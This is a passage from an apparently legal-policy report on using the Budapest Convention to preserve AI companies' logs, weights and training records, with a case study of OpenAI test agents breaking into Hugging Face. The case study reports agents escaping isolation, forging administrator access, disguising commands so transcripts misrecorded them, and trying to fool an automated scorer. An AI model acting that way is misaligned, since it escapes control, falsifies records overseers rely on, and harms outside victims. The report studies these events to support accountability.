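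In a Norwegian murder case, the police needed a year to obtain content from Facebook. The content arrived during the trial and proved important. The court convicted both defendants, and they lost their appeal. Norway cited the case to the T-CY as a reason for having preservation.

The American time limits are too short for these delays. In the hospital case, Portugal's formal request reaches the United States on 10 June 2027. The logs arrive around 10 December if the reply takes six months, and in June 2029 if it takes 24. But the second 90-day preservation period ends on 21 September 2027, and section 2703(f) does not mention a third. To keep the data safe after that, American officials might have to make a new preservation request or obtain an early search warrant, and they would have to remember to do so while their office may be handling hundreds of similar cases.

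The data can also expire before the formal request arrives, and poor drafting makes this more likely. In 2017, 33 states told the Cybercrime Convention Committee that their own requests were specific and complete, but states receiving requests often complained that they left out important facts or even the sender's contact details. The committee found the 33 states' replies rather optimistic.

The committee considered whether longer preservation periods would help. Most of the states with a fixed limit had chosen 90 days, but Australia, Denmark, Lithuania and Malta allowed about twice that. Another 12 had no limit or set the period case by case. Nearly all states permitted renewal; only Bulgaria and Japan said they did not. The committee thought states could either combine generous periods with easy renewals or drop time limits, and that they should check the exact terms with each other in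 every case to avoid mistakes.

Australia's rule is probably the most useful model of those the committee collected. Once the police serve a preservation notice for a foreign country, the telecoms company must keep the communications until the police withdraw the notice, which they must do if the foreign country makes no formal request within 180 days. The data therefore isn't lost if an official forgets to renew an order, and the company doesn't have to keep it forever for an abandoned investigation. Norway's approach is simpler, as its authorities typically extend preservation for a foreign state without waiting for that state to ask.

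### Requests that nobody follows up

Croatia told the T-CY in 2012 that the promised formal request often never comes. This is one country's impression, given without figures, but it fits the committee's finding that the complexity of mutual legal assistance put states off using preservation.

Investigators may abandon a request because they no longer need the data, for example because the suspect has confessed or the police have found the same conversation on a seized phone. This fits the purpose of preservation, which is meant to be easy enough to use before investigators know whether they will need the data. In other cases, a prosecutor has probably dropped a line of inquiry that could have solved the case because of the forms, the translation costs and the likely wait of a year. An outsider can't tell which happened, and the company that stored the data usually can't either.

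Better organisation could prevent some of the losses. In Estonia, the same officer handles a case from the preservation request to the final request for the evidence, so one person always knows when the data will expire. When a police unit sends the preservation request and a justice ministry sends the request for the evidence, each may assume the other is tracking the deadline.

### What nobody counts

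The T-CY reported in 2012 that there were no reliable statistics on preservation. In some countries several offices could send requests, those offices used different names for the requests, and some requests were part of a larger procedure. Five years later, 22 states said they kept or could produce statistics on mutual legal assistance involving electronic data, but very few had given the committee any. Portugal thought exact figures were impossible to produce, because prosecutors often deal directly with colleagues abroad, so no central office sees the request. At the 2022 meeting, several contact points asked for an application to track what they send and receive. The network's directory was still a text document that the Council of Europe circulated.

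A count of the network's requests would also leave out many preservation requests, because investigators may instead use the G7 countries' parallel network, which had 101 members in 2024, or write to the company directly.

Participants at the annual meetings do describe successful cases. In 2023, Serbia described an investigation into a fraudulent investment scheme that began with a request from Germany's contact point and led to 16 arrests in three countries. Such cases are good evidence that the contact points can start an investigation quickly. But participants naturally present the cases that went well, and it is often unclear whether the outcome depended on preserved data.

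The evidence is strongest for the first step. Contact points usually answer within hours, and a large American provider can preserve data without waiting for a judge. No published figures show how often the data had already disappeared when a request arrived, how often it expired before the formal request, or how often it ended up in court. Portugal's contact point would count a request sent to the Californian company even if the company had already deleted its logs.

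## Which AI logs and which investigations would the convention cover?

The Budapest Convention does not mention AI, but the general terms of Article 16 cover nearly any record that an AI company stores and nearly anyone who holds such a record. The convention is much less useful for non-criminal investigations, and it cannot be used to preserve records that nobody saved.

### Almost any stored record counts

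Article 1 defines computer data as "facts, information or concepts" recorded in a way that a computer can process. A prompt, an alert from a safety filter and a table of test scores all fit. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that the data must be in electronic or other directly processable form, which excludes an engineer's handwritten notes. The data does not have to concern a communication, so business records also count, including a developer's internal records of a training run.

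Article 16 refers to ordering "a person" to preserve data, whereas several other articles refer to a service provider. In the hospital case, US authorities could address an order to the AI company, to the cloud company whose servers it rents, or to a contractor that tested the model before release. If the intruder had used a freely downloadable model, the authorities could address the order to the person who ran that model at home.

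The recipient of a preservation order must have the data in their possession or control. When discussing the same words for production orders, the drafters thought that a person controls remotely stored data if they can freely produce it, but that being technically able to access it is not necessarily enough. A contractor who can log in to the developer's log archive, but has no other control over it, would therefore probably be the wrong recipient.

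National law can be narrower than the treaty. Section 2703(f), the American rule, binds only companies that provide electronic communication or remote computing services. A company that runs a model for customers over the internet probably provides remote computing, but a laboratory that only trains models for its own use may not. US authorities might then need a search warrant or another court order to secure the laboratory's training logs, which could be deleted before the order is issued.

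### Model weights and saved versions

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A saved version is a copy of the weights from a particular moment, sometimes with the information engineers need to resume training from there. Both are computer data because they are information in a form a computer can process.

The definition of computer data includes programs, but whether weights are a program is debatable. The explanatory report describes a program as a set of instructions that a computer can execute, and weights are arguably just numbers that other software reads. The distinction doesn't affect preservation, which covers data of any kind, but it could matter under Article 6. That article requires Parties to criminalise the sale of a device, "including a computer program", designed or adapted primarily for offences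 such as illegal access, if the seller intends it for that use. Someone who retrained an open model to break into hospital computers and sold the resulting file might argue that weights alone are neither a device nor a program. A court may well reject that argument, since the file would have little other purpose.

A company ordered to preserve a model's weights could keep offering the model and training its successors, as long as it kept one intact copy of the specified version.

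An expert could not test how the agent behaved that night with the weights alone, because its behaviour also depended on the company's standing instructions to the model, the tools it could use, and the software that ran it. According to the explanatory report, police who seize data in a search may also take the programs needed to access it. Article 16 has no similar provision, so a prosecutor who wants a working copy of the agent should also list the instructions, tools and software in the request.

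### Is an AI company a service provider?

Article 1 defines two kinds of service provider. The first, such as an email company, gives its users "the ability to communicate by means of a computer system". The second, such as a company that hosts the email on its servers, processes or stores data on behalf of the first kind or its users.

A chatbot company is the first kind of provider only if typing to a model counts as communicating. The explanatory report supports both readings. It describes providers as letting users communicate "with one another", which fits email better than a conversation between one person and a model. It also excludes businesses that merely provide content, such as the owner of an ordinary website. But the words "with one another" are not in the treaty, and elsewhere the report notes that people now exchange data with computers and refers to "communicating parties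 (human beings or computers)". The narrower reading is probably closer to what the drafters intended in 2001, though the treaty's wording also allows the wider one.

Some AI companies would qualify as service providers anyway because of other services they offer. A company that lets several people join the same chat gives them a way to communicate with each other. If its model drafts replies inside an email service, the company processes data on that service's behalf. A large company might therefore be a service provider for one product while its status for another is unclear.

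Preservation does not depend on the answer, but some of the convention's other powers do.

| Power | Whom it concerns | If the AI company is not a service provider |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation (Articles 16 and 29) | Anyone who holds the data | No effect |
| Production, search and later disclosure of stored data (Articles 18(1)(a), 19 and 31) | Anyone who holds the data | No effect |
| Quick disclosure of a communication's path (Articles 17 and 30) | Service providers involved in the communication | The AI company might dispute that it must reveal the VPN company before the formal request |
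| Orders for subscriber information from companies that offer services in a country (Article 18(1)(b)) | Service providers, including some based abroad | Portugal could not use this power to order the company to name the account holder |
| Real-time collection of communications (Articles 20 and 21) | Service providers, or the authorities using their own equipment | The authorities might have to collect the data themselves |

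The Article 18(1)(b) power looks especially useful for identifying an intruder, because the provider does not have to be in the country that issues the order. But the T-CY acknowledges in its guidance on the article that enforcing such an order abroad raises further problems, and that some Parties may insist on mutual legal assistance.

The same question affects the convention's Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022. It would let investigators obtain subscriber information directly from a service provider in another Party. In an emergency, they could also use the 24/7 contact points to obtain stored data from a provider without a formal assistance request. By January 2026, 52 states had signed the protocol but only two had ratified it (Council of Europe, 2026). That June, the T-CY was still urging Parties to ratify it so that investigators could use these tools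 (Council of Europe, *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee*, 2026).

The T-CY could clear up much of the uncertainty with a guidance note, a short document in which the Parties record how they understand the treaty. Eurojust's *Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2024) counts 13 such notes, on subjects from spam to ransomware. The notes do not bind the Parties, but the committee has used them to apply the 2001 treaty to later technology without amending it.

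The T-CY could issue a guidance note on AI. It decided in December 2024 to set up a working group on AI, and the Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) lists guidance notes among the steps the group may recommend. The group's main task is a study of crimes committed against or by means of AI systems, investigators' use of AI, and the safeguards that should apply. The study includes electronic evidence, but the terms of reference do not mention preserving AI companies' logs. The committee asked for the final study at its meeting on 12 and 13 October 2026.

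### Records that nobody stored

The convention's drafters considered requiring service providers to routinely collect and keep traffic data for a fixed period, but could not agree on it. They also said that Parties do not have to restrict services that keep no such records. A state can therefore fully comply with the convention while its AI companies sell services with zero data retention, though other laws may require those companies to keep logs.

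The explanatory report gives several reasons why data may not exist. A company may never have collected it accurately, or a privacy law may have required its deletion before anyone knew that it mattered. The company may also have no business reason to keep it, such as when customers pay a flat rate. That last reason also applies to AI. A developer that charges for each unit of text needs usage records to bill its customers, while one that sells a monthly subscription has less need for them.

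Temporary state, such as the intermediate results a model produces while it works and the files in an agent's workspace, is harder to classify. The treaty does not define "stored", but the explanatory report's practical test is whether the company could reasonably preserve the data in response to a request or order without acquiring new technical capabilities.

The calculations behind a single word of a reply last a fraction of a second, so they fail this test. A background response that stays on disk for ten minutes would almost always be gone before a foreign request arrived. The files in an agent's container are more likely to pass. If the hospital noticed the intrusion while the agent was still working, the company could probably copy the files with its existing tools, and an order could require it to do so.

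The encrypted intermediate results that OpenAI may hold for up to 24 hours are a borderline case. A fast contact point could pass on a request within that time. But if the company had no way to extract the results in usable form, the convention would not require it to build one.

If the attack is still under way, investigators can use Articles 20 and 21, which cover future communications. A provider only has to help within its existing technical capability, but according to the explanatory report this includes switching on features it has but does not normally use. Suppose the intruder's company has zero data retention and the agent is still inside the hospital's network. If the AI company counts as a service provider and can log a single account, the authorities might be able to make it start, though they would get nothing from before then. Article 21 also limits the interception of content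 to serious offences, which each state defines for itself, and the drafters expected much stricter safeguards than for preservation.

### How exactly must a request describe the logs?

Articles 16 and 29 both require that the data be "specified", but neither defines how specific a request must be. The explanatory report's comments on other powers give some guidance. Production orders usually concern particular subscribers, and investigators cannot use them to collect a provider's customer records indiscriminately for data mining. Real-time collection must not become a "fishing expedition", in which investigators gather data hoping to discover a crime.

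Inference logs are easy to specify when investigators have an account name or a session number. If they have only an intruder's ransom note and suspect that a chatbot wrote it, they could ask several AI companies to preserve any conversation that contains a distinctive sentence from the note. That request is arguably specific enough, because it concerns one crime and describes identifiable data, while a request for every conversation about hacking hospitals would almost certainly be too broad. But even to comply with the narrower request, each company would have to search its users' conversations for matches. The case for light safeguards assumes that preservation leaves the data unexamined, and that assumption is weaker here even if no official sees the results.

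Eurojust describes the convention's powers as serving investigations of "specific individuals". These must include people the police cannot yet name, since the explanatory report describes using preserved traffic data to identify a suspect. The Lisbon prosecutor's request also does not name the intruder.

Deployment and training logs pose a different problem, because an outsider rarely knows what the company calls its records. The prosecutor cannot have the deployment logs preserved and then look up the model version in them, because Article 17 allows early disclosure only of traffic data. A safer request describes the record by its connection to the incident, such as "the model version that handled this session at 02:14 on 1 March, with its settings and filter alerts". The company can look up the other details. For training logs, the prosecutor could ask for records of tests of that version's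 ability to break into computers, covering the six months before its release.

Article 29 also requires the request to explain how the data relates to the offence. That link is hard to show for training logs in a case against the intruder, because an inventory of the training data does little to identify who typed the prompts. It is much easier to show if investigators suspect that someone at the company released the model knowing what it would do.

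### A crime must be under investigation

Article 14 limits the convention's domestic powers to "specific criminal investigations or proceedings", and a request under Article 29 must name the offence under investigation. The powers cover the crimes the convention defines, any other crime committed by means of a computer system, and electronic evidence of any crime.

Some countries' laws restricted the powers to a list of cybercrimes, so the T-CY adopted a guidance note in June 2023 to clarify that they apply more widely. The note's examples of other offences covered include murder, corruption, drug offences and the manipulation of sports competitions. The committee agreed that the cooperation rules have the same broad scope. Unlike the interception of content, preservation is not limited to serious offences. If a patient died after following a chatbot's advice, and national law treated the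 death as a possible negligent homicide, prosecutors could ask another Party to preserve the conversation. They could do the same for a breach of an AI law that carries criminal penalties, although a country that has made the dual criminality reservation might refuse if the breach is not a crime under its own law.

The convention helps less in cases against the developer as a company. Article 12 lets each Party decide whether a company's liability for the convention's offences is criminal, civil or administrative. According to the explanatory report, a provider is not liable merely because a customer committed a crime on its system. An investigation of a manager or engineer would still be criminal, even in a country that never prosecutes companies.

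Many of the people who might want AI logs cannot rely on Article 29 because they are not investigating crimes. An AI regulator may be deciding on an administrative fine, a government safety institute may want to know why a model behaved dangerously, and an accident investigator may need to find the cause without assigning blame. The hospital's lawyers may want logs for a civil suit against the developer. Eurojust notes that Article 29's limit to criminal matters also excludes crime prevention and intelligence gathering.

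Under the explanatory report, a "competent authority" may be an administrative body if national law empowers it to collect evidence in criminal investigations. A regulator with such powers could use preservation to investigate a suspected crime, but not for its routine inspections.

This limit matters most for near misses. Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a practice network, and the agent escapes and reaches a real company's server in another country, but an engineer stops it before it does any damage. The logs could help other developers prevent a worse incident, but if nobody suspects a person of a crime, the safety institute in the server's country cannot use the convention to have them preserved. It is a separate and difficult question whether an agent's act can be a crime when no human intended it.

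A parallel criminal investigation can partly fill this gap, because police can ask for preservation before they have a complete case. If the police later obtain the logs, national law may let them share these with a regulator. Where no other assistance treaty applies, Article 28 lets the state supplying the data forbid its use outside the stated investigation, but that state must expressly set the condition. The regulator would still depend on the prosecutor, because a prosecutor who dropped the criminal case would also drop the planned request for the data, which was the reason for preserving the logs.

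The table applies these rules to each type of record. In every row, a regulator, safety institute or accident investigator without criminal powers can benefit only if someone else is investigating a crime.

| Record | Does the convention cover it? | Who could use preservation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference logs | Yes, if the company stores them | Police and prosecutors investigating a user or a stolen account | Prompts and outputs under zero data retention, and anything the user types after the order |
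| Deployment logs | Yes | The same investigators, to check the inference logs, and those investigating the developer's staff | Any duty under the convention to create these logs, and a standard way to describe them in a request |
| Training logs | Yes, as business records | Mainly investigators who suspect a crime by someone at the developer | A clear link to the offence in most cases against users |
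| Weights and saved versions | Yes, as computer data | Investigators who need to test how the model behaves | Versions that engineers have overwritten, and the software and settings if the request omits them |
| Temporary state | Only if it lasts long enough for the company to save it with existing tools | Investigators who learn of the crime while the agent is still running | Nearly everything once the agent has finished |

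## What could preservation have secured after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but they escaped onto the internet. For about a week, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked anyone.

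The case is a good test of the convention's method because both companies have described the break-in in detail and outside researchers have read many of the logs. No government is known to have used the convention in this case.

### From the first alert to the public statement

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI later published and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

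| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store. They take it offline and keep its contents. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents compromise Hugging Face's production servers. |
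| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies realise that they are probably investigating the same incident. |
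| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |

Hugging Face counts the agents' actions from 9 July, but OpenAI dates the compromise to 11 July. Both dates may be right, since OpenAI says the agents took over a base on an outside service on 9 July. A request for the logs of 11 to 13 July would have missed the first two days.

The companies also disagreed at first about how the agents got into Hugging Face. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report also mentions a malicious dataset, so the accounts are now closer. There is a smaller discrepancy about OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face, which Willison (2026) lists under 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental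 attack*.

### Who held the records

| Holder | Records | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Server logs, which helped it reconstruct about 17,600 agent actions | What the agents did on its systems |
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning, their messages to each other, internal alerts, and saved versions of the models | Why the agents attacked, and what staff knew |
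| Modal, a cloud company, and one of its customers | Activity in the customer's workspace, which the agents used as a base | Where the agents connected from |
| A storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Files that the agents kept in a user's account, and probably access records | What the agents took and when |
| Several small web services that relayed the agents' requests | Possibly connection records | Missing parts of the agents' route |

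The last three rows are based partly on what such services usually log. Hugging Face obtained some of the outside evidence without waiting for a government. According to the security company HiddenLayer, Hugging Face combined its own logs with agent logs recovered from the outside base.

Only OpenAI could explain the attack from the agents' side. Ticong (2026) points out in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that a victim sees only what its own systems capture, while the company running the agents has the fuller record.

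### What OpenAI kept and what it wiped

OpenAI's staff had to save evidence and remove the agents at the same time. On 5 July they saved the contents of the compromised software store. By 20 July they had also saved files from the Organization 1 account, and that day OpenAI copied the messages the agents had left for each other. It later moved the saved versions of the main model into restricted storage, so experts could in principle still test it.

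But OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the surrounding cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI does not say whether anyone copied the machines first. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised servers too. Rebuilding is normal after a break-in, because an intruder may have left a way back in, but it can destroy evidence within hours. A preservation order that reached OpenAI on 22 July might have come too late for the wiped machines.

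The agents also put the evidence at risk. On 13 July they forged administrator access to the system that held their messages, and on 19 July other agents regained that access, so agents could probably have edited or deleted some messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers it unlikely that such changes affected the copy in any way that matters, but cannot rule it out. A copy made on 18 July would have excluded any changes made on 19 July, but not any made on or soon after 13 July.

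Preservation also could not have corrected log entries that were false from the start. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had disguised some of their commands, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The examples were small experiments and easy to spot, and OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

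### What outsiders were able to read

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the records of their prompts, reasoning and tool use. Ticong reported on 27 July that OpenAI had not publicly agreed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, writes that Delangue asked for redacted traces, with sensitive details left out.

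OpenAI instead let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. The three received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Investigators probably could not have resolved this disagreement from Hugging Face's logs alone.

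A preservation request could also easily miss relevant logs. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for every agent that had interacted with the main message board and found 1,196. An order to preserve "the logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face" might have protected only the smaller set and left the rest subject to OpenAI's usual deletion rules.

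Even in the larger set, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' workspaces had reset. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the researchers had to estimate the times. They also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents made mistakes.

OpenAI chose the period the researchers would examine and could redact non-public information from what they published. METR says that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the text. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents during training. A prosecutor who wanted to know why staff let the test continue on 27 June would therefore need other records,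 such as staff messages and notes on the alert.

### Who told OpenAI to keep its records

State attorneys general wrote in a letter that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI. The FBI declined to comment for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). US authorities do not appear to have publicly confirmed a federal criminal investigation, and it is unclear whether any other country opened one. The FBI may have asked companies to preserve data without announcing it.

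That letter seems to be the earliest public demand for preservation. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states sent it on 3 August, three weeks after the intrusion ended. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything about the unreleased model, any earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and staff concerns about the tests. The letter was not an order, but they warned that a court might penalise OpenAI for losing evidence if a lawsuit followed.

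Alabama went further. Its attorney general announced an investigation on 24 August, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) forbids OpenAI to destroy or lose relevant documents, wherever they are, and requires it to report any loss immediately. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must state who destroyed it, when, how and why. Those answers might show whether the wiped machines held anything that staff had not copied.

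California's attorney general has also opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

Alabama's investigation concerns consumer protection, not a crime, so it would not have justified a request under Article 29 if OpenAI had kept its logs in another country. The states' letter and Alabama's subpoena also went only to OpenAI. If one of the outside services deleted its connection logs after 30 days, the entries from 9 to 13 July disappeared between 8 and 12 August, before Alabama announced its investigation.

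### If a foreign prosecutor had acted on 16 July

Suppose some of the affected Hugging Face servers were in France, and a French prosecutor opened a criminal investigation the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. This scenario and its consequences are hypothetical.

Most of the preservation request would have been easy to write. The suspected offence was illegal access, the relevant dates were 9 to 13 July, and the companies involved might soon delete their logs. Naming the custodian of the logs would have been harder, because Hugging Face said at the time that it did not know which model had powered the agents. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one running on the attacker's own computers, in which case there might have been no AI company with logs to preserve.

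The prosecutor could not reasonably have asked every AI company to preserve all its agents' logs for five days. But the prosecutor could have sent a few large developers a list of the internet addresses, account names and stolen credentials from Hugging Face's investigation, and asked them to preserve any logs that contained these details. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in in much this way on 20 July, when its staff recognised Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Sharing a list of stolen credentials is risky, so the prosecutor would have had to make sure that they no longer worked.

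The prosecutor might have done better to start with the outside services. The prosecutor could have named Modal or the storage service as the custodian without knowing who had sent the agents. Once the US authorities had the connection records preserved, they could have used their powers under Article 17 to find out where the agents had connected from. This depends on how much Hugging Face knew by 16 July. It did not publicly describe the outside base until its report of 27 July. The agents had also sent requests through several other services, so tracing them might have taken longer than the four days OpenAI needed to discover its own role.

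On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Neither company says when Hugging Face found the name. If Hugging Face already had it on 16 July, the prosecutor could have saved time by identifying OpenAI in the first request. The two companies were in contact on 17 July, but only about whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI as a customer.

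A request that reached OpenAI by 18 July could have secured a copy of the message board before agents regained administrator access to it on 19 July, and the contents of the compromised machines before staff wiped them. It would also have alerted OpenAI that its own agents might be responsible, perhaps in time to prevent the further break-in on its systems on 19 July. US officials would probably have relied on section 2703(f). OpenAI might have argued that this rule covers the services it provides to customers, not its internal tests, but it seems more likely to have cooperated.

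### What Article 26 could have added

Article 26 of the convention lets a Party send another Party information from its own investigations without a request. The sender must think the information could help the other Party investigate one of the convention's offences or lead it to request cooperation. The sender can require confidentiality or set other conditions, which bind the other Party if it accepts the information on those terms.

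In the hypothetical French case, if the FBI had learned on 20 July that OpenAI was involved, it could have told the French prosecutor that day. That would have saved only one day, since OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It would have been more useful for the FBI to pass on privately the account names, server names and exact times that a prosecutor needs to specify the data, which OpenAI's announcement did not give. The FBI could also have named any affected services in other countries.

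Article 26 matters more when the victim does not know about the attack. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Two of the three had not noticed. If such an organisation were in Portugal, the Portuguese police would have no reason to request anything until someone told them. An American investigator who knew of the case could use Article 26 to tell them.

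But sharing under Article 26 is voluntary, and the article does not require a company to tell its own government anything, though state reporting laws may. The information must also come from an investigation, so if the company keeps quiet and no authority is investigating, there is nothing to share. Receiving a tip does not preserve any data either, and the Portuguese police would still have to send a preservation request.

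### Was there a crime to investigate?

Article 2 requires Parties to criminalise access to a computer system without right, but only when the access is intentional. The drafters left the meaning of intent to national law. A court cannot convict an AI agent, so a prosecutor would have to show that a human intended the access. OpenAI's staff told the agents to exploit software flaws within a test and tried to keep them off the open internet. Nobody appears to have wanted them to attack Hugging Face, and The Record quotes Delangue as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent".

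A person can break into a computer intentionally without malice, for example out of curiosity, although Article 2 lets Parties require a dishonest purpose as well. In some countries, including Germany, intent can also cover a result that a person foresaw as possible and accepted. A prosecutor there would want to know what staff understood on 27 June and what they expected when the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages to each other at the time. Staff messages and records of the alerts could support or contradict that.

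Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, see a plausible case for recklessness under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They argue that a company takes a known risk if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and runs it with a connection to outside networks. But the provision they cite applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and then recklessly causes damage, so showing recklessness about the damage would not remove the need to show intentional access.

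The lawyers also point to a 1991 appeal decision that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Morris deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

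A preservation request requires a criminal investigation, but not proof that someone committed the crime. On 16 July, the evidence looked like the work of a human hacker using AI, so a request based on illegal access would have been ordinary. After 21 July, the French prosecutor could have named OpenAI but would have had less reason to suspect that anyone intended the attack. The prosecutor could still have legitimately investigated whether someone at OpenAI had foreseen and accepted the attack. A Party to the Convention cannot demand dual criminality before preserving data about illegal access.

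If the prosecutor had then ruled out intent and turned to a negligence offence, that protection might no longer have applied, and a Party with the dual criminality reservation could have refused a new request. Data preserved under the first request would still have been kept for at least 60 days, or until mid-September if preservation began on 16 July. METR published its findings on 26 August, so the prosecutor could have read them before deciding whether to request the logs.

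## Do AI laws ensure that there are logs to preserve?

METR could study the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had recorded its agents' work, apparently for its own purposes. No AI law clearly required OpenAI to make those records, and without them a French preservation request would have had nothing to preserve.

A legal duty to create and keep logs could close this gap. The most detailed such duty is in the EU's AI Act, but it does not apply until December 2027 and will not cover most chatbots and agents.

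### The EU's logging duty

The EU AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices. *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and monitor how it works in practice.

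Article 12 does not require the system to record everything. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants might log that version 4.2 gave applicant 318 a low score at 10:05 and that a recruiter overrode it at 10:20, but not log the application itself. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result.

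The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, according to aai-institute's *Record keeping*. If a hospital runs a high-risk patient-triage system on its own servers, the hospital will probably have to keep the logs, because the manufacturer may not have them.

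With six months' retention, the log entry of 1 March would have survived until 1 September, and the Lisbon prosecutor would have had more than five months to save it instead of five days. Preservation would still have been necessary, because a reply to the formal request can take longer than that.

None of these logging duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a month earlier the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

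Even after the deadline, a provider can keep selling a system without meeting the new obligations if it lawfully sold at least one unit of the same model before the deadline and the design hasn't materially changed, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). AI companies redesign their products often, so many will probably lose this exemption within a few years. Providers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

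The Act's definition of high-risk leaves a larger gap because it depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. An ordinary coding agent does not become high-risk when an intruder uses it to attack a hospital. After December 2027, the Act will require logs from the hospital's triage system but generally not from the agent used to break into its network.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act also restricts changes to the AI system itself. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them. Under paragraph 6, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to inform authorities before it wiped the machines its agents had compromised, if the wiping was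 part of its investigation.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so Article 73 arguably has nothing to apply to before then.

### What the EU can demand from chatbot companies now

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

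Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 notes that this is a separate duty, under Article 55. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed but Meta has not, sets out how to comply. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026), signatories must track and document serious incidents, analyse their root causes, and keep the documentation for at least five years. The code also calls for them to keep documentation of each model, including earlier versions of it, for ten years after the model's release.

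Five years is much longer than the 30 days for which most prompts are kept, but the code does not clearly require companies to keep the underlying logs. A company could keep a careful account of an incident for five years while letting the agent transcripts expire. An investigator who doubted that account, as METR doubted OpenAI's view of its agents' goals, could not check it against the transcripts. The duty also starts only when a company recognises an incident as serious, and by then the earliest logs may be gone.

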